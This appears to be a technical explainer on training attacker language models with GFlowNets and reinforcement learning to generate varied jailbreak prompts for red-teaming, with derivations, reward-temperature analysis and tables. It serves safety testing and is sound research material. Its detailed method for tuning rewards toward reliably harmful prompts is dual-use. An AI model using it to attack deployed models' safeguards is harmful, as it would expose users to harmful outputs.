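# Training attacker language models with GFlowNets to sample jailbreak prompts in proportion to reward

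## Background: language models trained to attack other language models

Red-teaming a language model means searching for prompts that make it respond harmfully, so that its developers can correct those failures before release. Human testers do much of this work, but they are expensive and slow. In automated red-teaming, developers train a second language model, the attacker, to write prompts for the model being tested, the target. A prompt scores higher the more harmful the target's responses are. Most methods train the attacker to get the highest score it can. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are instead meant to train it to produce every kind of effective prompt, each with a frequency roughly in proportion to its score.

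"Jailbreaking" usually means getting around the safeguards built into a model, whereas red-teaming looks for weaknesses in order to fix them. The two overlap heavily, but the GFlowNet attackers in this literature mostly write a whole request from scratch. In the better-known kind of jailbreak, the attacker adds a suffix to a harmful request that someone else supplies. The first team to build a GFlowNet attacker left that kind to future work.

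### One training step

Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) describe the basic loop in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They generate a prompt, collect the reply and classify it. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) describe four steps for the version in which the attacker learns.

The attacker, like any language model, writes its prompt x one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities that depend on the text so far. The target receives x and generates a response y in the same way, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. A harm classifier, a separate model for recognizing harmful text, then takes the prompt and response together and returns a score between 0 and 1. An update rule adjusts the attacker's weights based on that score, and the loop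 repeats with the slightly changed attacker.

In this basic version, training changes only the attacker, while the target and the classifier stay fixed. The attacker can be much smaller than the other two models. Yun and colleagues use a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker against targets of up to 7 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter classifier.

Perez and colleagues deliberately assumed no access to the target model's weights or gradients, so the method applies to any model that accepts text and returns text. Without that access, the attacker's training signal is only one number per response, with no indication of which words led to it. Computing each number requires generating a full response from the target and running the classifier on it. The attacker learns about harm only through the classifier, so it also learns the classifier's mistakes.

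### Why one failure is not enough

A single prompt that reliably produces a harmful response is a valid finding, but developers can do little with it alone. They use the attacker model's output to test and fix the target model, and both tasks require varied prompts.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) argue in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* that testing needs broad coverage. If the attacker finds only a few of the prompts that trigger bad responses, the rest go untested and the developer doesn't know they exist. An attacker also inherits biases from its training text, so it writes about some subjects far more than others. Perez and colleagues warn that a failure found on only a few generated prompts may therefore be common with real users, and they recommend examining small groups of failures as well as large ones.

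Developers usually repair the target model through safety tuning. In the procedure from *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the developer takes about a thousand prompts from the attacker, instructs the target to refuse each one, and records the refusals. The developer then trains the target to give those refusals when it sees the prompts without the instruction. A thousand rewordings of one request make a poor training set, because the target may learn to refuse that request but remain vulnerable to other attacks.

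### REINFORCE, PPO and the terms added to the reward

Methods differ in how they update the attacker. The attacker receives a score but no correct answer to copy, so the natural choice is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow.

REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is the plainest of these rules. The attacker samples a batch of prompts, and the update raises the probability of those that scored well. In the form that *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives for this whole class of methods, the direction of the update is the average over the samples of

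A · ∇ log p(x)

where p(x) is the attacker's probability of writing x, ∇ log p(x) is the change in the weights that would make x more likely, and A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better x did than expected. Suppose that the attacker averages a harm score of 0.5. A prompt that scores 0.9 has an advantage of 0.4 and becomes more likely; a prompt that scores 0.1 has an advantage of −0.4 and becomes less likely. (Bare REINFORCE uses the raw score in place of A. Subtracting the average leaves the direction of the update the same in expectation and makes it less noisy.)

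A single lucky batch can make such an update too large. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), reduces this risk. For each token, it computes the ratio between the probability under the current weights and the probability under the weights that generated the batch. Once the ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, moving it further in the same direction does not increase the objective. For example, if ε is 0.2 and a successful token had a probability of 0.10 when the attacker sampled it, raising that probability above 0.12 in that round does not increase the objective further. PPO normally also trains a value function, which predicts the reward still to come and is used to estimate A, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

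Neither rule gives the attacker any reason to go on writing readable text. If some string of nonsense happens to score well, the attacker will learn nonsense, and nonsense is of little use to a developer who wants to know what real users will run into. (It is also easy to block with a simple filter.) Red-teaming researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drift away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the attacker from before reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximize becomes the average over the attacker's prompts of

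h(x, y) − λ · [log p(x) − log p_ref(x)]

where h is the harm score, p_ref(x) is the reference model's probability of x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A prompt that the attacker has come to favour and that the reference model finds wildly improbable costs a great deal.

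Perez and colleagues included this penalty partly to stop the attacker from settling on one prompt. Hong and colleagues found that a larger λ increases variety by keeping the attacker close to the reference model, but this makes the attacker less effective because the reference model may be bad at red-teaming.

Curiosity-driven red-teaming rewards the attacker for generating novel prompts. It keeps the harm score and the KL penalty, trains with PPO, and adds three terms to the reward. The first is an entropy bonus, −λ_E · log p(x), which keeps the attacker's choices random by favouring prompts to which it assigns low probability. The other two are novelty bonuses, which compare each prompt with every prompt the attacker has generated so far in training. The word-level bonus is the negative of SelfBLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a sentence shares with a collection of other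 sentences. The meaning-level bonus uses sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to sentences so that similar meanings lie close together. It is the negative sum of the similarities between the new prompt's embedding and those of all the earlier prompts, so it can penalize a reworded prompt whose repetition SelfBLEU can miss.

As a result, a prompt earns less reward each time the attacker generates it again. The developer also has to tune several weights against one another (λ, λ_E and one for each novelty bonus), and Lee and colleagues later reported that they had trouble balancing variety and harm.

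### Mode collapse

All these additions are meant to prevent mode collapse, in which the attacker concentrates on one or a few kinds of prompt. The problem appeared in the earliest experiments, when Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Before training, their attacker's questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. After reinforcement learning with A2C, a method related to PPO, and with the weakest of the three KL penalties they tried, the figure passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. Lee and colleagues saw a REINFORCE attacker write essentially a single prompt, and Yun and colleagues report that even attackers with explicit diversity objectives often end up writing prompts in a few easy categories.

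### GFlowNets, from molecules to prompts

The method Lee and colleagues applied to this problem comes from chemistry. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) set out to propose molecules for drug discovery. A computer can score a molecule cheaply but unreliably. Laboratory tests are more reliable but far more expensive, so chemists send molecules to the laboratory in batches. A batch of near-identical molecules wastes the test, especially if the computer's score was wrong for all of them. Standard reinforcement learning produced such batches because it tended to settle on one or a very few good molecules.

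Bengio and colleagues instead trained a model to build each molecule with probability proportional to its reward. The method's name comes from their picture of the task as fluid flowing through a network of pipes. Fluid enters at a single source, which stands for the empty molecule. Each junction is a partly built molecule, and each pipe leaving it is a possible next step, such as attaching a particular fragment. The pipes end at finished molecules, where the amount of fluid that drains out equals the molecule's reward. The model is trained to learn flows that balance, so that as much fluid leaves each junction as enters it. When the flows balance, the amount entering at the source equals the sum of all the rewards, and a builder that starts there and picks each pipe with probability proportional to its flow will reach each finished molecule with probability proportional to its reward.

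Much of the original work on GFlowNets dealt with the fact that the same molecule can be assembled in many orders. Bengio and colleagues proved that a method which treats each order as a separate object will oversample molecules that have many. With equal rewards, a molecule with ten assembly orders would be sampled ten times as often as a molecule with one. Text written left to right, token by token, does not have this problem, because only one sequence of steps leads to a given sequence of tokens. *Flow of Spans* (2026) therefore describes token-level GFlowNets as a degraded form of the framework, and Lee and colleagues note that for sequences GFlowNets are equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an established method that rewards randomness as well as success. Red-teaming thus makes little use of the machinery for handling multiple assembly orders, but it keeps the goal of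 sampling in proportion to reward and the training rules that can learn from prompts the current attacker did not write.

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) extended GFlowNets from molecules to language models in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. They wanted to sample text that is easy to score but hard to generate, such as the missing sentence in the middle of a story or the chain of reasoning that links a question to its answer. In a simpler first demonstration, they asked a model with 6 billion parameters for random whole numbers up to 100, which it produced very unevenly. PPO taught it to stay within the range but left the numbers badly skewed, because the reward was the same for every valid number and so did not favor the neglected ones. GFlowNet training made the numbers almost perfectly uniform, reducing the KL divergence from 3.37 to about 0.0001. Hu and colleagues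 acknowledge that ordinary supervised training would also have worked here, because uniform random numbers are easy to generate as training data, but most of the tasks they cared about have no such supply of correct samples.

GFlowNets suit red-teaming because scoring a prompt takes one run of the target and the classifier, but nobody has a ready supply of prompts drawn in the right proportions. Lee and colleagues posted their paper in May 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, credit it as the first application of GFlowNets to red-teaming. The reward combines the harm score with a measure, computed with the reference model, of how natural the prompt reads. The attacker learns to produce each prompt with probability equal to its reward divided by the sum of all rewards, and is then trained further on the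 best prompts collected during this first stage. Lee and colleagues tested the method on five targets, from GPT-2 to the safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared it with methods including REINFORCE and the curiosity-driven PPO attacker. Moksh Jain and Yoshua Bengio are authors of all three papers in this line of work, from molecules to prompts, so the early evidence comes from a fairly small group of researchers.

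Later work has mostly tried to fix problems with the original method. In September 2025, Yun and colleagues, again including Bengio, argued that a GFlowNet attacker still concentrates on easy failures. They proposed safety-tuning the target at intervals during training and restarting the attacker each time. In May 2026, Kwon and colleagues published the Stable-GFlowNet paper, which attributed much of the instability to the running estimate of the sum of all rewards that the original method has to learn. They removed this estimate by comparing prompts in pairs, and added filters against noisy scores and gibberish. In July 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft Research reached a similar diagnosis in *GFlowRL*, a paper on training large reasoning models that uses red-teaming as one test area alongside mathematics and programming. They replaced the learned estimate with an average over each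 batch of outputs.

The most recent paper, *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (August 2026), applies Lee and colleagues' method to newer models. Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, from the telecoms company Turkcell and Yıldız Technical University in Istanbul, tested it in English and, for what they believe is the first time, in Turkish. They found that the original starting prompts contained a lot of hate speech and many near-duplicates, so they cut the collection to 2,500 and added 600 prompts of their own. Their main experiments pair a 1.7-billion-parameter attacker with a 4-billion-parameter target, sizes they chose because of hardware costs, and don't include a PPO attacker for comparison.

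## Sampling in proportion to reward compared with maximizing it

Training a GFlowNet attacker starts from a target distribution, which fixes how often the attacker should write each possible prompt:

p*(x) = R(x) / Z

Here R(x) is the reward of prompt x, which is always positive. The normalizing constant Z is the sum of R over all possible prompts. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one, but there are too many prompts to compute Z directly.

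Suppose only three prompts existed, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Z, the sum of the rewards, would be 2.0, and an attacker sampling in proportion to reward should write the first prompt 45% of the time, the second 40% and the third 15%, for an average reward of 0.77. An attacker trained only to maximize its average reward would do best by writing the first prompt every time, for an average of 0.9, because moving probability from any lower-scoring prompt to the best one always raises the average.

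Ties in reward complicate this a little, and they are common in red-teaming because a harm classifier may score thousands of prompts close to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies the extreme case in which every output scores either 0 or 1. Any distribution over the successful outputs then has an average reward of 1, whether it covers all of them or repeats a single one, so maximizing reward neither requires the attacker to collapse onto a few outputs nor discourages it.

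### What the KL penalty does to the optimum

So far the comparison has been with bare reward maximization. The KL penalty that red-teaming researchers usually add changes the optimum completely. Write r(x) for the average reward that prompt x earns over the target's responses. The quantity to maximize is

Σ p(x) · r(x) − λ · Σ p(x) · log [p(x) / p_ref(x)]

where both sums run over all prompts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best p. The probabilities have to sum to one, so add a term c · (Σ p(x) − 1), with c a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero:

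r(x) − λ · (log [p(x) / p_ref(x)] + 1) + c = 0

Solving for log p(x) gives

log p(x) = log p_ref(x) + r(x)/λ + a constant

and the constant is the same for every prompt. Taking exponentials,

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/λ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". So the ideal attacker under a KL penalty is also a proportional sampler. It writes what the reference model would write, reweighted towards prompts with high rewards.

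Dymetman proves a stronger statement. If p* is this optimum and Z its normalizing constant, then for any attacker p, good or bad, the penalized objective equals

λ · [log Z − KL(p ‖ p*)]

Because Z does not depend on the attacker, maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the attacker to p*. This direction, called the reverse KL divergence, averages over the attacker's own prompts.

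Now compare the reward that Lee and colleagues gave their GFlowNet attacker. With the naturalness temperature γ set to 1, it is

R(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(ℓ(x)/β)

where ℓ(x) is the average of log h(x, y) over the target's responses and β is the harm temperature. Put ℓ(x) in place of r(x) and β in place of λ, and the two formulas are identical. Lee and colleagues used γ = 1 and β = 0.1 as their defaults. A PPO attacker rewarded with the mean log harm score, under a KL penalty of strength 0.1, would thus have exactly the same optimum as their GFlowNet attacker.

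The entropy bonus in curiosity-driven red-teaming doesn't leave this family of distributions. Adding it with weight λ_E moves the optimum to

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x)^(λ/(λ+λ_E)) · exp(r(x)/(λ+λ_E))

which flattens the reference model's preferences, as a γ above 1 does in Lee and colleagues' reward. The novelty bonuses are another matter, because they change with every prompt the attacker writes, and the distribution that would maximize the reward keeps moving during training.

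### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

The same algebra lies behind the equivalence with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning that Lee and colleagues mention in a footnote. The entropy of an attacker, H(p) = −Σ p(x) · log p(x), measures how spread out its choices are: zero if it always writes the same prompt, and larger the more evenly it divides its probability. Maximum-entropy methods maximize the average reward plus a multiple of H. Take log R(x) as the reward and 1 as the multiple, and the objective becomes

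Σ p(x) · log R(x) + H(p) = log Z − KL(p ‖ R/Z)

which is largest when p(x) = R(x)/Z, the GFlowNet target. The KL penalty already has such an entropy bonus inside it. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out, subtracting the KL divergence from a reference model is the same as adding the entropy and the average of log p_ref(x).

Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, worked out when the equivalence holds. For objects that can be assembled in many orders, such as molecules, the learner needs an extra reward at every step to correct for the number of orders. For text, a single reward of log R(x) at the end is enough. The multiple of the entropy must also be 1. If it were 0.5, the attacker would learn to sample text in proportion to R(x) squared, a much more concentrated distribution.

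This casts doubt on some early evidence for GFlowNets. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that when Bengio and colleagues compared their method with PPO on molecules, they gave PPO an entropy multiple below 1 and no correction for assembly orders, so PPO had a different target distribution. Tiapkin and colleagues ran an ordinary maximum-entropy algorithm, a variant of deep Q-learning, with the right settings on three kinds of task. On small grids where they could compute the target distribution exactly, it approached that distribution faster than the GFlowNet losses when all methods used the same fixed rule for assembly orders. On molecules, it found more distinct high-scoring regions than any of the GFlowNet methods. None of these tasks involved language, so the experiments provide little evidence about how PPO would perform as an attacker. But they suggest that much of the diversity credited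 to GFlowNets comes from the choice of target distribution, which a reinforcement-learning algorithm can use too.

### The gradient, and prompts from elsewhere

If the optimum is the same, perhaps the training step still differs. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, showed that on average it often doesn't. Trajectory balance, the loss that Lee and colleagues used, squares the gap

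δ(x) = log Z + log p(x) − log R(x)

where Z is now a running estimate. The gradient of the square with respect to the attacker's weights is 2 · δ(x) · ∇ log p(x). The gradient of the reverse KL divergence is the average, over the attacker's own prompts, of [log p(x) − log R(x)] · ∇ log p(x). Apart from the factor of 2, the expressions differ only by log Z · ∇ log p(x). That term averages to zero over the attacker's own prompts, because probabilities sum to one and raising some of them must lower others. So the expected trajectory balance gradient is exactly twice the reverse KL gradient.

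In reinforcement learning terms, the update is REINFORCE with log R(x) − log p(x) as the score and the estimate of log Z as the average to subtract. Subtracting this estimate can make the update less noisy, but it doesn't change the expected direction. *Trajectory balance* (2022), the paper that introduced the loss, contains an early version of this result in an appendix. For molecules, the model may also learn a distribution over assembly orders, and the match with REINFORCE then holds only for part of the training. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) notes that this complication disappears when each object has a single order, as text does.

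All of this assumes on-policy training, in which the attacker learns only from prompts it has just sampled. When prompts come from elsewhere, a reverse KL learner has to multiply each prompt's contribution by an importance weight, which is the current attacker's probability of writing the prompt divided by the probability under the policy that produced it. If one old prompt in a batch is now fifty times as likely as when it was sampled, its weight of 50 can make it outweigh the rest of the batch. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that these weights usually make the gradient very noisy, and that trajectory balance doesn't need them. The gap δ(x) should be zero for every prompt, regardless of its source, so the loss can use old prompts without reweighting.

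Whitammer and colleagues measured how much this helps on a problem small enough to check exactly. The models had to sample causal graphs, networks of arrows between variables, in proportion to how well each graph explained a dataset. There are about 29,000 possible graphs with five variables. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the correct distribution, a distance measure that is zero for a perfect match.

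| Training method | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 0.277 | 0.0005 |
| Reverse KL | 0.306 | 0.656 |

With on-policy training, trajectory balance and reverse KL performed almost equally well, as the theory predicts. Off-policy data improved trajectory balance by a factor of about 500 but made reverse KL twice as bad. A molecule task gave the same ranking with smaller gaps, and reverse KL was also more sensitive to the learning rate there. The factor of 500 comes from a task with five-variable graphs, which is very different from writing red-teaming prompts, so it surely won't carry over. Still, these results are the clearest evidence in this literature of an advantage that comes from the GFlowNet loss itself. PPO lacks this advantage because it depends on fresh samples.

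### Log scores, raw scores and the size of the penalty

In Lee and colleagues' red-teaming experiments, the reinforcement-learning baselines maximized the raw harm score, which lies between 0 and 1, while the GFlowNet used its logarithm. The next table compares two prompts to which the reference model assigns equal probability, one with a harm score of 1 and one with a lower score. It shows how many times more often an optimally trained attacker produces the higher-scoring prompt when λ and β are both 0.1.

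| Harm score of the weaker prompt | Raw score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 0.1 | 8,100 | 10 billion |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 10²⁰ |

Choosing between the raw score and the log score makes little difference near the top of the scale but a very large one further down. With the raw score, a completely harmless prompt is weighted only about 22,000 times less than a perfect attack. If fewer than one in 22,000 of the reference model's prompts succeed, which is conceivable for a well-defended target, an ideal attacker trained on the raw score still writes mostly harmless prompts. With the log score, those prompts have almost no probability in the target distribution.

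The log score also gives an attacker something to learn from before any prompt works. Raising the classifier's score from 0.001 to 0.01 makes a prompt 10 billion times more likely under the log score and 9% more likely under the raw one. This helps if the increase reflects real progress towards a harmful answer, but if it is only noise in the classifier, the attacker will learn from that noise.

The penalty strength is harder to compare across experiments than it looks. For rewards of 0 or 1, Dymetman gives a formula for the share of successful outputs at the optimum. With A for the share that succeed under the reference model, it is

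A · exp(1/λ) / (1 − A + A · exp(1/λ))

If an attacker's prompts succeed 3.7% of the time before training, as Perez and colleagues reported for theirs, λ should be about 0.18 to reach 90% at the optimum. Against a tougher target, where one in a thousand of the same attacker's prompts succeeds before training, a λ of 0.18 yields only about 19%, and the developer would have to lower λ to 0.11 to get back to 90%. A fixed λ therefore gives a different balance of success and variety on each target, and a fixed β in a GFlowNet reward has the same drawback.

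Lee and colleagues' implementation details give β and γ for the GFlowNet but no λ for the baselines, so it is hard to tell why their REINFORCE attacker collapsed even with the KL penalty in its objective. For any λ above zero, the exact optimum spreads over many prompts. Perhaps λ was so small that the optimum was still very narrow, or perhaps training never got near the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits the first explanation better, because it treats collapse as the natural result of maximizing expected reward and the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

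### Does reverse KL cover every mode?

Liu and colleagues write that minimizing the reverse KL divergence encourages a policy to cover all the high-reward modes (regions of similar high-scoring outputs) in proportion. This is true at the exact minimum, since the divergence is zero only when the attacker matches p* everywhere. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* makes the stronger claim that a model trained this way cannot collapse, because the optimum gives every option some probability. However, that probability may be 10⁻³⁰, too low for any developer to ever see the option sampled, and a trained attacker is never exactly at the optimum.

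When training falls short of the optimum, the result depends on which mistakes the objective penalizes most. Reverse KL averages over the attacker's own prompts, so it leaves out any kind of attack that the attacker never writes. Suppose that p* splits evenly between two kinds of attack, and the attacker reproduces one perfectly and ignores the other. The divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. By Dymetman's identity, this lowers the penalized objective by λ · log 2, which is 0.07 when λ is 0.1. Missing half of the attacks worth finding is then no worse than a drop of 0.07 in the average harm score. Ignoring 99 of a hundred equally weighted kinds lowers the objective by 0.46. The forward KL divergence, which averages over the target distribution instead, would be infinite in both cases, but computing it requires samples from p*, which the attacker is supposed to provide.

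*ARMOR* (2026) found a related asymmetry when training language models with a reverse KL penalty. Increasing the penalty sharply reduced the reverse KL divergence from the reference model, but the forward KL divergence fell much more slowly. The trained models avoided text that is unlikely under the reference model without recovering all the text that is likely under it.

Dymetman built a small example in which such an objective sharply reduces variety. The outputs are the 27 possible sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the nine whose first and last tokens match count as successes. The model he trained could see only the previous token when choosing the next, so it could not represent the ideal distribution. Because it couldn't see the first token when choosing the third, the easiest way for it to succeed reliably was to memorize an answer. With a penalty of 0.2, it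 put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token throughout, and with a penalty of 0.1, it put 97% on just one sequence.

The same model could produce much more varied outputs. When it was fitted to the ideal distribution with forward KL, it stayed far closer to that distribution, but only about 39% of its outputs succeeded, compared with nearly 100% for the collapsed version. With such limited memory, the model had to trade variety against success. A modern attacker can use its whole prompt, so this limit doesn't apply, and Dymetman presents his argument as a qualitative prediction about imperfect models, with no formal guarantee. But he adds that a model with enough memory to represent the ideal distribution also collapsed under a weak penalty, because collapsing was the quickest way to raise the score.

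*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that GFlowNets can have the same problem. It criticizes FlowRL, a GFlowNet-style method for training reasoning models, for still minimizing reverse KL and so remaining prone to settle on a few modes. This criticism is fair for a GFlowNet trained only on its own fresh samples, because the gradients match. Training on stored prompts as well can counteract the problem. If the attacker has stopped writing a successful prompt that is still in storage, log p(x) for that prompt is very low, the gap δ(x) is large and negative, and the update raises the prompt's probability. On-policy training would not make this correction, because the attacker no longer samples the prompt. However, the correction works only for kinds of attack that have already been found, and Liu and colleagues describe the ideal distribution as the fixed point of their loss, with no guarantee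 that training reaches it.

### Near-copies

Even an attacker model that matched the target distribution perfectly might disappoint a developer, because the distribution is defined over strings and the developer cares about kinds of attack. Two prompts that differ by one comma are separate strings, and each gets its own share of the probability.

One request might work in a thousand wordings and another in only one, all with the same reward. If we ignore the reference model, an exact sampler would produce the first request 1,000 times out of 1,001. Bengio and colleagues corrected a similar oversampling of molecules by adding up the different orders in which each molecule can be assembled, since they all lead to the same molecule. Their framework can't do this for rewordings because it has no way to identify two different strings as the same request.

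The reference model reduces the effect of having many wordings. With γ = 1, a request's total share is the reference model's probability of writing it in any wording, multiplied by a weighted average of exp(ℓ(x)/β) over those wordings. A request with a thousand wordings then gets the same share as an equally harmful request with only one, provided the reference model gives both requests the same total probability. With γ = 2, the number of wordings matters. A request whose probability is split evenly among a hundred wordings gets ten times the share of an equally likely and equally harmful request with only one.

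At the default setting, the kinds of prompts the attacker writes depend mostly on the reference model. If that model writes about one subject a hundred times as often as another, and prompts on both are equally harmful, a perfectly trained GFlowNet attacker keeps the same ratio. Small differences in score widen such gaps. At β = 0.1, prompts that score 0.95 are about three times as likely as equally natural prompts that score 0.85. Yun and colleagues complain that GFlowNet attackers still concentrate on easy failures, but this may not be a failure of training, since the objective is for a large family of natural, reliably harmful prompts to dominate the samples. The basic GFlowNet reward also doesn't penalize rewordings, because it lacks the bonus that curiosity-driven red-teaming gives to prompts with new meanings.

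## The reward and its two temperatures

Lee and colleagues multiply a harm factor by a naturalness factor to get the reward of a prompt. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log R(x) = (1/β) · mean of log h(x, y) + (1/γ) · log p_ref(x)

The mean is taken over the target's responses to the same prompt, and the logarithms are natural. Lee and colleagues sample five responses per prompt and set the harm temperature β to 0.1 and the naturalness temperature γ to 1. Each temperature divides its term, so a smaller value gives that term more weight.

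What counts as natural depends on how they prepared the reference model. Their attacker is GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They first trained it briefly on 3,003 harmful prompts from two public collections. The reference model is a copy of the attacker at that stage, so it assigns higher probability to text that resembles those collections. Editing the starting prompts, as Ozcam and colleagues did, therefore changes both the reward and the attacker's starting point.

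### Averaging over responses

The formula averages the logarithms of the harm scores, which gives the logarithm of their geometric mean. Two responses that score 0.99 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.50 but a geometric mean of about 0.10. A prompt that works only some of the time therefore gets a much lower reward than its ordinary average would suggest.

Dividing by β makes the penalty for a low score much steeper. With five responses and β at 0.1, the harm factor is the product of the five scores, each squared. If four responses score 0.99 and one scores 0.01, the reward is 9,801 times lower than if all five had scored 0.99, although the average score is still 0.79. Ozcam and colleagues count a prompt as successful if its average over five scores is above 0.5, so their evaluation would accept this prompt even though a reward of this form nearly rules it out during training.

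Such strictness is reasonable in that a developer can more easily reproduce and study a failure that happens every time. But a real user who gets a refusal can ask again, so a prompt that works one time in five still exposes a vulnerability in the target. The logarithm also has no lower limit. If the classifier gives that one refusal a score of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the reward falls by another factor of 10,000, although a developer would read both scores as a refusal.

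Yun and colleagues average the raw scores and leave out the logarithm:

R(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(mean of h(x, y) / β)

Yun and colleagues attribute this objective to Lee and colleagues, whose own formula has the logarithm and therefore penalizes unreliable prompts much more. For example, one prompt's responses might always score 0.99, while an equally natural prompt's responses score 0.99 half of the time and 0.01 otherwise. At β = 0.1, an ideal attacker writes the reliable prompt 134 times as often as the other under Yun and colleagues' reward, and almost 10 billion times as often under Lee and colleagues' reward.

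They also respond differently to the scale of the classifier's scores. Suppose a new classifier halves every response's score. Under Lee and colleagues' reward, the target distribution stays the same, because every log reward falls by the same amount and the normalizing constant absorbs the difference. Under Yun and colleagues' reward, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling β.

Some changes in the scale of the classifier's scores still matter after taking the logarithm. If one classifier's scores are the squares of another's, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.1 becomes 0.01, both rank responses in the same order. But squaring doubles every log score, which has the same effect as halving β. A value of β tuned with one classifier may therefore be wrong for another.

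This could partly explain what Ozcam and colleagues saw when they replaced the classifier Qwen3Guard with LlamaGuard. In Turkish, the attacker trained with LlamaGuard succeeded more often but wrote less varied prompts, while the reverse happened in English. Changing β also trades success against variety. But because the results moved in opposite directions in the two languages, a simple difference in scale can't be the whole explanation, and the classifiers may also disagree about what is harmful. Ozcam and colleagues report neither temperature, which makes the cause harder to identify.

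### How β weighs strong prompts against many weak ones

This example ignores the naturalness term and assumes that only 1,011 prompts exist. One has a harm score of 0.99, ten score 0.9, and a thousand score 0.1. At β = 1, each prompt's reward equals its score, so the best prompt contributes 0.99 to the total reward, the ten good ones 9, and the thousand weak ones 100. At β = 0.1, the reward is the score raised to the tenth power, which turns 0.9 into 0.35 and 0.1 into one ten-billionth. The table shows how often an exact sampler would draw from each group.

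| β | Best prompt | Ten good prompts | Thousand weak prompts | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 8.2% | 90.9% | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 20.6% | 79.4% | less than 0.00001% | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.07% | practically none | 0.99 |

A developer would want the middle row. At β = 1, the attacker mostly samples prompts that rarely work, because there are so many of them. At β = 0.01, it stops sampling ten good prompts because they score 0.09 less than the best one, a difference that no harm classifier measures reliably.

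In this example the ten good prompts get the largest share for any β between about 0.04 and 0.48, so β doesn't need to be set precisely. But that range depends on how many prompts have each score. *QGFN* (2024), a paper on controlling how strongly GFlowNets favour high rewards, gives a harder example from chemistry, with a million molecules at a reward of 0.9 and only a dozen at 1. For the dozen to get half of the samples, β would have to be below 0.01. Nobody knows how many weak prompts exist for a given target, so the right β can't be calculated in advance.

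### Harm against naturalness

The naturalness term complicates the choice, because β also decides how much harm is worth relative to ordinary wording. This is easier to see with 1/β taken outside the sum:

log R(x) = (1/β) · [mean of log h(x, y) + (β/γ) · log p_ref(x)]

The two temperatures affect the ranking of prompts by reward only through their ratio, β/γ. Halving both preserves this ranking but doubles the differences in log reward, so the distribution becomes more peaked. Halving β alone shifts the distribution towards more harmful prompts and moves harmful but unusual prompts up the ranking.

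At Lee and colleagues' settings, raising a prompt's harm score from 0.01 to a perfect 1 adds about 46 to its log reward. Differences in wording can change it more. Lee and colleagues list three grammatical prompts from their attacker, all with nearly perfect harm scores. The reference model gives the shortest a log-probability of −26, and the other two −83 and −88. The gap between −26 and −83 is 57, which is more than the 46 gained from the higher harm score. The shortest prompt could have a harm score of only 0.003 and still earn as much as the prompt at −83 would with a perfect score.

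Lowering β would give harm more weight. Lee and colleagues expect the attacker would then produce strange text that the classifier wrongly scores as harmful, because the probability the reference model assigns to the text would count for too little. Lowering γ risks making the attacker write very natural prompts that don't work.

Removing the naturalness term altogether also fails. When Kwon and colleagues trained attackers on the harm score alone, they got no successful attacks, because the attackers converged on gibberish that got small rewards from the classifier. Multiplying the score by the reference model's probability raised the number of unique attacks to 14 with the original GFlowNet loss and 20 with their own loss. They attribute these low numbers to the reference model confining the attacker to text that the model already rates as likely. They got up to 108 by replacing the multiplication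 with a cutoff for text that isn't fluent enough.

### Long prompts

The log-probability of a prompt is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Each of these is negative, so a longer prompt almost always scores lower, even if its words are just as predictable.

However, length explains only part of the gap of 57. The shortest of the three prompts has ten words and loses about 2.6 per word, while the one at −83 has seventeen words and loses about 4.9 per word. At the shorter prompt's rate, seven extra words would account for 18 of the gap, and the other 39 comes from less predictable wording. At the longer prompt's rate, the 46 points gained by going from harmless to perfect would offset only about nine words.

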